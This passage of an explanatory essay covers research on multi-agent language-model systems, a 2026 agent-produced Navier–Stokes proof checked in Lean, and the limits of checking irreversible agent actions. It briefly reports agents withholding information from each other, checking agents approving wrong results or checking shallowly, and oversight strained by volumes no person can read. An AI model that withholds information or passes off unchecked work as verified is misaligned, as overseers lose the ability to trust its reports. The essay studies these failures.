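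The number of agents had no significant effect by itself. The most robust finding was that additional agents helped less, and often made results worse, once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. In a smaller experiment with up to nine agents, one Google model did best with seven, while a stronger one did best with fewer when its agents debated as equals. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with around eight agents on app development tasks. That figure does not measure how predictable a group of eight is.

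Kim and colleagues also tried to predict the results with a formula based on the model, the task and measurements of how the agents coordinated. It selected the best of the five arrangements for 87 per cent of the configurations they had held back, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. It was much worse at predicting success rates, with an R² of 0.373 on held-back data, where 0 means no better than always guessing the average and 1 means perfect. A simpler formula that used only the model's capability and the numbers of tools and agents reached 0.360, so the coordination measurements added very little. The held-back configurations also came from the same six sets of tasks as those used to fit the formula, and predicting success rates on an entirely new set proved difficult.

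An engineer may therefore be able to choose a good arrangement for a familiar kind of task without knowing how often it will succeed. This helps in judging design changes, but the formula doesn't predict what the agents will do in a particular run.

Each model worked in all five arrangements, so the experiment separates the effect of the arrangement from the effect of the model. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of interaction, because every arrangement had the same total budget and each member of a group could therefore do less reasoning than an agent working alone. The largest loss, 70 per cent, occurred in groups whose members sent each other no messages, so confusing messages can't have caused it.

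### What goes wrong in failed runs

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined 1,642 records of runs from seven popular systems and sorted the failures into 14 types. About 44 per cent were failures of system design, such as unclear instructions or roles. Another 32 per cent were failures between agents, such as one agent withholding information or ignoring what another had written. The remaining 24 per cent were failures of checking, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result.

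These labels describe where a failure became visible, which may not be where it began. An agent that ignores another agent's message may have received a badly designed message, or its model may be poor at using long texts. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that root causes are hard to separate. Redesigning a system without changing its model improved its success by up to 15.6 per cent, which is their best evidence that the arrangement matters. This isn't conclusive, because clearer instructions can also compensate for a weakness in the model.

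*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analyses 3,211 failed discussions on subjects including medicine, coding and finance. Many of the failures emerged only after the agents had first seen each other's answers. Some groups suppressed a correct minority answer or agreed too early. This timing points to interaction more directly than a label does, but the collection contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often the same exchange of answers corrected a group that had started out wrong.

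### Ten thousand agents and one proof

Groups of thousands of agents can still be useful, despite what these studies might suggest. The strongest example is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speed in a finite time. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that in September 2026, after roughly 88 hours of work, about 10,000 OpenAI agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

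Nobody could have foreseen how the agents would get there. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the company assigned some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. It had also given agents a related problem about fluids without viscosity, and was surprised when nearly 100 of them solved it in about 50 hours. Nobody could have followed the work closely either, because the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, which would take one person roughly 700 years to read without a break.

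OpenAI's researchers steered the effort. After the first success, they moved agents over from other problems, collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the rest. They also replaced the model with a newer version partway through. The proof is therefore weak evidence that thousands of agents can organize themselves, but it shows that a huge and unpredictable group can produce a result people can rely on.

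They can rely on it because it was checked afterwards. Another OpenAI model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Scientific American writes that this certification "all but guarantees its correctness". As with Claude's proofs about software, the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so replacing the model partway through did not weaken it.

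But Lean checks only the finished proof, so it can't settle a dispute about how the agents arrived at it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on closely related problems, asked whether OpenAI's models had learned from drafts he had entered into the company's coding tool. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw his work, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from his use of its products helped improve its models.

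### Why checking works less well for actions

A reliable checker changes the effect of adding more attempts. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 10,000 succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995 per cent

When agents search for a proof, one success is enough, because the checker rejects the failures and they do no damage. Now suppose that 10,000 agents each take one action that nobody can undo, so every action has to be safe. If each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm, the chance that none of them does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Real agents share ideas and mistakes, so their attempts aren't independent and these figures are only illustrations.

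People can also write down in advance everything a proof must establish. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, had published the exact statements to be proved. But an instruction such as "reduce our delivery costs" leaves out most of what the company cares about, such as keeping its customers. Even with a good requirement, checking a proposed action means predicting its effects, which requires a model of the customers, the roads and the other agents.

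Some actions can be partly checked before they take effect. Agents can edit a copy of a program, and a developer can run tests before replacing the original. An agent can leave its emails as drafts for a person to approve. These checks prevent some of the accidents that *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* warns about, such as a repeated run sending the same email twice. But tests cover only what someone thought to test, and Cemri and colleagues found that the checking agents in existing systems often checked only shallowly. A person who has to approve thousands of drafts a day may not check them much more carefully.

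A user can test whether a policy committee's recommendation depends on how the question is worded by rewording it in 20 ways that keep its meaning and counting how often the decision changes. If it changes in eight of them, the user should put little weight on the first answer, however well the committee argued for it. A recommendation that never changes may still be wrong, and nobody can check it the way Lean checks a proof, because reasonable people disagree about which option is best.
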